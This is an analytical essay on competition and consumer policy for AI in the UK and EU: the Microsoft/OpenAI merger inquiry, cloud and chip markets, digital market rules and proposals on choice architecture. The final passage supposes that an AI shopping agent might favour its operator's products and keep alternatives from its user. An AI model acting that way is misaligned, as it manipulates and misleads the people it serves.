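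The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, four days before Fletcher's last board meeting. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days with Microsoft's support. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven these events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal was made public, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign unless Altman came back.

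Compute gave Microsoft more leverage than its formal rights did. Microsoft could not appoint a director, but it had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and the CMA thought this allowed it to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI also talked to Microsoft about possible deals with other companies. In 2023 a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product did not go ahead, but the published decision omits so much confidential detail that it is hard to tell whether Microsoft was the reason. Microsoft did seem content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

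In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, but OpenAI could use other suppliers for anything Microsoft did not provide. OpenAI could also build capacity, mainly for research and training, through Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only compute supplier for OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on its models.

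The CMA gave these changes particular weight when it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had been worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, for example in cloud computing and office software, but it never had to decide whether that worry was justified.

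The case exposed a gap in the law. A large company can gain influence over a start-up too small to attract attention, and then become far more important to it without reaching the next level of control. The Furman panel's main proposal on mergers, a "balance of harms" approach, would not have closed this gap. It would have changed how the CMA weighs the effects of a merger, but the CMA never reached that stage in four of these five deals.

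### Rescue or capture

In a civil-society submission to the CMA in May 2024, the free-expression group Article 19 (2024) argued that the deals, despite their different legal forms, all served to bring promising start-ups under the control of large firms before the start-ups could become a serious threat. It also thought the firms had designed the deals to escape scrutiny, and it wanted the CMA to act before AI became concentrated, as online search had.

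CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, defended Amazon's deal with Anthropic. It pointed out that Amazon had a minority stake, that the agreement was not exclusive, and that Anthropic had other partners and could find more. Amazon's cloud customers also gained another model to choose from. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, defended partnerships more broadly. Its *AI Partnerships and Competition* argued that they often help competition by giving start-ups the capital, infrastructure and distribution they need, and that there was little evidence of harm.

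ICLE nevertheless agreed with Article 19 that firms often structure these deals to stay below merger thresholds. The two organisations mainly disagree about what would have happened without the deals, particularly whether a start-up like OpenAI could have raised the same money on looser terms.

OpenAI's later history suggests that developers gain bargaining power as they succeed. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and a few months later it won more freedom over compute. It had also launched a business version of ChatGPT, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's customers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Microsoft had neutralised OpenAI as a rival. But OpenAI had an unusually popular product, and a less successful start-up might be stuck with its original terms.

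Some critics also doubted the CMA's independence. It formally launched its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, while the government was pressing regulators to support economic growth. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quoted Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence for this, because it followed 15 months of preliminary work. But Curling's suspicion is hard to rule out, since the CMA itself said that no "bright line" separates material influence from control.

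### Cloud and chips in 2025

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) were fairly optimistic about competition. CERRE, where Fletcher is a research fellow, published the paper, but the views are theirs, not hers. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a stake in the conclusions, supported or contributed to the project, as did the French and Belgian communications regulators, Arcep and BIPT.

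Cloud computing was concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 75% of the public cloud market and almost all new AI projects on public clouds. Meyers and Bourreau called this a potential concern, but noted that developers often use several suppliers. Of the 13 AI developers in their table, eight used more than one of the five listed cloud companies, but 11 used at least one of the big three. The table doesn't show how much compute each developer bought from each supplier or how easily it could have switched suppliers.

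New cloud suppliers were growing, and OpenAI agreed to buy $11.9 billion of compute from one of them, the AI specialist CoreWeave. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave and given it early access to new chips, apparently to avoid depending too heavily on a few huge customers. Nvidia's dominance in chips was therefore giving some help to competition in cloud. Its H100 chip could cost $40,000, compared with $10,000 for a chip two generations older. Barclays expected Nvidia to supply almost all the chips for training the most advanced models, but to have only about half the market for inference (running a model after training), because Google, Amazon and several start-ups had designed competing chips.

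The growth of inference could also help smaller cloud companies, since many of them cannot afford the facilities needed for training. But Meyers and Bourreau found that a developer that adapts a model with a cloud company's own tools may be able to use the result only on that company's platform, which would prevent it from moving the model to a cheaper supplier.

Meyers and Bourreau reached their favourable verdict on AI models by relying on signs of dynamic competition, such as heavy investment, frequent innovation and prices below cost. These signs are reasonable to consider in a young market, where shares can change quickly. But much of the investment came from the same large firms whose influence was in question, so it is weak evidence that developers could do without them. Prices below cost may show that firms are fighting for customers, or that only firms with rich backers can stay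 in the market. Meyers and Bourreau acknowledged that investors will not tolerate losses forever and that some developers may close or merge.

### Who leads in late 2026

By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest publicly available models. Two fairly young companies were competing with one of the largest incumbents, which is a much better result than the CMA's unfavourable scenario of 2023. But Google has its own cloud, and Anthropic and OpenAI both grew with large investments from cloud companies. It remains unclear whether a developer can produce a leading model without that kind of backing.

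Smaller developers have also put competitive pressure on the leaders. Meyers and Bourreau gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model cheaply, partly by training on the outputs of other models. They thought it was too early to tell whether a few large models would become essential inputs for many smaller developers in this way.

Cheap rivals like DeepSeek limit what the leading developers can charge for work that does not need the best model. But models that anyone can download do little to reduce dependence on cloud companies, because most businesses still have to rent compute to run them. On this evidence, there is more reason to worry about lasting market power in chips and cloud than in models.

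Cloud companies could still use that position against independent developers. Meyers and Bourreau found little evidence that they were doing so, and thought this was partly because nobody knew which developers would succeed. A cloud company that fears missing the next big product has good reason to supply and invest in several developers, even if some compete with its own models. That reason will weaken if the winners become clear. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Partnering for Innovation* (2026), reported that European regulators spent much of 2025 working out how merger rules should apply to technology partnerships, and opened new investigations into arrangements involving the largest firms.

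## Digital market rules, consumer choice and AI services, 2024 to 2026

Unlike merger law, which applies only to deals, digital market rules cover how a powerful firm uses its position, however it gained that position. Fletcher argued for such rules in 2019 and 2023, and both the UK and the EU now have them in force. So far they have applied to AI mainly where it is part of an older product, such as a search engine.

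### AI in the UK's first designations

The UK regime took effect in January 2025. That October, the CMA gave Google strategic market status (SMS) in general search. Later that month, it gave Apple and Google SMS in mobile platforms, meaning the operating systems, app stores and browsers on phones.

In its search decision, the CMA included two AI features as part of Google's search service. AI Overviews are generated summaries shown above Google's ordinary results, and AI Mode answers searches as a conversation. The CMA left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, because it was too uncertain how such assistants would develop, but said it would keep that choice under review.

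Google's models power all three, so the boundary depends on the product, not the technology. There is a good case for this boundary, because Google dominates UK search but had to catch up with OpenAI in chatbots. However, people can ask AI Mode and Gemini the same questions, and if they switch from AI Mode to Gemini, the rules would no longer cover those questions.

In January 2026 the CMA consulted on a requirement that would let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search results. This would reduce search engines' advantage in web data, which the CMA had noticed in 2023. The mobile designations could matter as much, since a phone's maker decides which assistant is built in and what other assistants can do on the device. But designation only gives the CMA the power to set rules, and it must justify each rule separately.

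### The EU's rules and cloud computing

Before the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) passed, legislators added virtual assistants to its list of services, but not AI models. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants or cloud services.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) relies on counting users, which suits cloud services poorly because their customers are mostly businesses and people who visit a website rarely know whose cloud it runs on. In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish these in about 12 months. The third, which has a longer timetable, concerns whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing. In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission decided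 against revising the law for now and named AI and cloud as priorities.

Numerical thresholds have not made the EU's task easier in cloud computing, because the Commission has to investigate each company's position much as the CMA would. Fletcher had told MPs in 2023 that the thresholds did make the EU's task easier. The cloud case supports the criticism she co-signed in 2021, that size is a poor guide to gatekeeper power. The UK's search decision also supports her case for tailored rules, because the CMA could include new AI features without waiting for Parliament.

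Fletcher had conceded that tailored rules would be harder to enforce, and the CMA's pace supports her view. The CMA took nine months to designate Google in search, and three months later it was still consulting on requirements. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must comply with all the obligations within six months of designation. The CMA's delay matters more in AI, where a leading model can lose its place in less than nine months, than in search, where Google has led for two decades.

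### How poor choices weaken competition

Since leaving the CMA's board, Fletcher has written mainly about consumers. CERRE lists five publications by her up to February 2026, and none has AI in its title. The three most recent are about consumer law and choice architecture, the way a website or device presents options to users.

In 2022, as the CMA's senior independent director, Fletcher signed a foreword to its paper *Online choice architecture*, which urged businesses to check whether their designs complied with competition and consumer law. She returned to the subject with Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (Busch and Fletcher, 2024). The paper starts from the well-known findings that people tend to keep the default, pick what appears first or most prominently, and stay with what they have. They do this because careful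 decisions take time and these shortcuts often serve them well. Defaults are strongest when people read them as a recommendation from someone who has compared the options.

A company has less reason to improve its product if customers won't switch to a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could spend £1 million to make its assistant better than the one built into a phone. If 100,000 people then preferred it and all of them switched, at £20 each, the improvement would bring in £2 million. But if 70% of them stayed with the built-in assistant out of habit, it would bring in only £600,000. The developer would lose money, so it leaves its assistant as it is, and even people who choose carefully have nothing better to switch to.

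Scale can make the problem worse. Busch and Fletcher gave the example of the EU's Android case against Google, which had used defaults to favour its own services. This kept rivals too small to put serious pressure on Google, and so protected its dominance. Busch and Fletcher also argued that if some firms gain by tricking customers, honest firms lose business, and customers who notice may come to distrust the whole market.

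A design can do this damage even if it contains nothing false and nobody intends the harm. An airline that pre-ticks the box for travel insurance may only want customers to think about insurance, but many will buy a policy they did not want. Busch and Fletcher therefore preferred the term "harmful online choice architecture" to the more common "dark patterns", which suggests deliberate trickery.

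### Choice screens, buttons and tests

The remedy closest to Fletcher's competition work is the choice screen for search engines and browsers, which she had covered in her 2023 chapter on the DMA. Busch and Fletcher argued that the current near-monopolist should appear lower down the list, even if most people would choose it, but still be easy to find for anyone who wants it. They acknowledged that the screen interrupts people who were happy with the default. They thought it near-impossible to weigh that drawback against the benefit to competition, and noted that in search the EU had put competition first.

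They also wanted regulators to use such screens sparingly. The EU's cookie rules produced so many consent requests that people stopped considering them, and too many choice screens could have the same effect.

A choice screen deals only with getting people's attention. They then need usable information, a fair way to compare the options, and an easy way to act on their decision. A company can obstruct any of these steps, for example by showing an alarming warning just before someone switches. Busch and Fletcher therefore wanted more laws, like the DMA, to ban companies from using design to get around users' rights. They also recommended standard cancellation buttons.

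Busch and Fletcher's proposals on testing could be especially useful to a regulator. Online companies routinely run A/B tests, showing two designs to different users and comparing the results. Busch and Fletcher wanted the largest companies to test important designs and keep the results, and wanted authorities and courts to be able to see past tests and order new ones where proportionate. They noted that an A/B test shows what people choose but not whether they chose well, and suggested following it immediately with a short survey.

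Mozilla, which makes a browser, and DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine, supported or contributed to the project, and both stand to gain from choice screens. Amazon, TikTok and two regulators, whose interests differ, also supported or contributed to it. The general evidence on defaults comes from a large academic literature, so these interests matter more for details such as where on the screen the market leader should appear.

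### What the 2024 papers contain on AI

Busch and Fletcher did not discuss foundation models or chatbots in their May 2024 paper. They dealt with AI mainly in a passage on the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. They noted that AI could make manipulation more sophisticated by tailoring it to the individual. But they found the ban confusing because it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which suggests that intent is necessary, and then to the "objective" or "effect" of distorting behaviour, which suggests that it is not.

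Busch and Fletcher's section on automated personalisation is also relevant to AI, although it is not about AI models. A company with enough data could learn which kind of pressure works on each customer and design the screen to match. An authority would struggle to prove this, because each customer sees a different screen and even the company may not know what its system showed. Busch and Fletcher suggested banning personalisation based on someone's emotional state and requiring firms that automate these designs to test them for fairness.

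A chatbot could make the same problem harder, since it can vary its wording with every reply. This extends their argument, but they did not write it themselves. Their closest remark was that people may react differently when they use a voice-only interface. A choice screen would then have to become a spoken list, which would make the options harder to compare.

They set recommendation algorithms aside, saying that these raise further issues. In separate research with Peter Ormosi and Rahul Savani, Fletcher has studied how recommender systems affect competition between suppliers. That research does not concern foundation models.

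In *Shaping the Future of European Consumer Protection* (December 2024), Busch and Fletcher discussed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission was preparing. They set out questions for the debate but made no immediate recommendations. Their five themes, none specific to AI, were the most harmful practices, legal uncertainty, consistent application, enforcement and simpler rules.

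### Chatbots and companions in the 2026 report

Busch and Fletcher published their recommendations in February 2026 with Michèle Ledger, a researcher at the University of Namur. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) covers subscriptions, children, addictive design and personalisation. It recommends rules that target identified risks, make rights easy to use through design, and involve intermediaries such as app stores as well as the seller.

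People forget to cancel subscriptions, and some companies make cancelling unduly difficult. Busch and colleagues warned that this could hamper competition between providers or steer it in ways that do not help consumers. They supported an easy cancellation button and reminders before a long contract renews. But they opposed requiring people to confirm every renewal, because someone who overlooked the message could lose their insurance. The proposals would presumably also apply to paid chatbot subscriptions, which the report does not discuss.

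It discusses chatbots as a form of customer service. The Commission was considering a right to reach a human being, as more businesses replaced call-centre staff with chatbots or AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks for someone. Busch and colleagues thought an always-available chatbot may suit simple questions, while many people, especially older ones, may want a person for complicated problems. EU law already gives consumers this right when they buy financial services at a distance. To spare small firms, they suggested limiting a wider right to contracts above a certain value. This would keep costs down, but it could leave someone with a small, persistent billing error without the right to speak to a person.

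In the chapter on children, Busch and colleagues also listed AI agents, along with online shops and gambling sites, among the services that can fall outside the EU's sector-specific rules for protecting minors. They wanted the new law to ban all online traders from showing children advertisements based on profiles of them, a ban that so far covers only online platforms.

In discussing addictive design, Busch and colleagues mentioned AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. Commission guidelines give a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of something the AI Act probably prohibits. Busch and colleagues still thought the Act left a gap, because it covers only addictive design that uses AI and its meaning is not yet clear. They proposed a rule for any feature that is persuasive, is designed mainly to keep people engaged and creates a risk of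 overuse or compulsive habits. Companies would have to offer effective controls, with safer default settings for vulnerable users. Because the rule does not name particular features, it could cover future designs, including those of chatbots.

Busch and colleagues wanted phone operating systems and games consoles to provide the controls on time, spending and notifications, so that people could set limits across all their apps at once. This would probably work better for users than separate settings in every app. But the controls would also have to cover apps installed from outside the official store, and Busch and colleagues acknowledged that this could undermine the DMA's attempt to limit the power of operating-system providers. They thought the approach worthwhile if someone could solve the technical problems. Apple, TikTok and Snapchat were among the companies that supported or contributed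 to the project.

### Does Europe need more rules?

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, argued that there was "no absence of rules" and that the problem was uneven enforcement. In its view, new requirements would duplicate old ones and burden companies that already comply, while others would go on ignoring the law. The argument had political support. By December 2024, most members of the European Parliament who had spoken about the proposed Digital Fairness Act did not seem to want an ambitious version, according to *Will the Digital Fairness Act be a Regulation?*, an article on a website that follows the legislation.

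Busch and colleagues accepted much of this. They wanted the law to fill gaps and simplify existing rules, but they rejected a general duty of "fairness by design" as too vague to enforce. They preferred that courts consider design choices when deciding whether a business had taken proper care. In 2024 Busch and Fletcher had similarly suggested extensive testing for the largest platforms, specific bans where the harm is obvious, and a duty of care proportionate to the risk for everyone else.

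But they did not accept that enforcement alone would be enough. Many app developers fall outside the EU's rules for online platforms, and the Commission's guidelines on protecting children are not binding. Existing consumer law can prohibit unfair practices but is poorly suited to making companies give users better controls. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have passed their own rules on subscriptions, so companies that sell across Europe already have to follow several sets of rules.

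Busch and colleagues' best answer is their point about national laws, because one EU rule could leave businesses with less to do. They also said that predictable consumer protection can help small firms enter a market, which is plausible, but they gave no figures. The Commission has estimated that the practices in question cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That suggests the problem is large, but it doesn't show how much of it a new law would remove.

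### When an agent does the choosing

Most of these remedies assume that a person is looking at a screen. AI agents that shop or switch suppliers on someone's behalf would change that. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026) includes a forecast that agents could handle between 10% and 20% of online shopping transactions in 2030. CERRE does not list the paper among Fletcher's publications. Busch wanted the law to be "agent-ready" in *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, but he was giving only his own view.

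An AI agent could reliably compare prices and cancel subscriptions for its user, which could remove much of the inertia that Fletcher has written about. It could also favour the products of the company that runs it, and the user might never see the alternatives. The choice of agent would then matter most for competition, and people may keep the one that came with their phone, as they now do with search engines.
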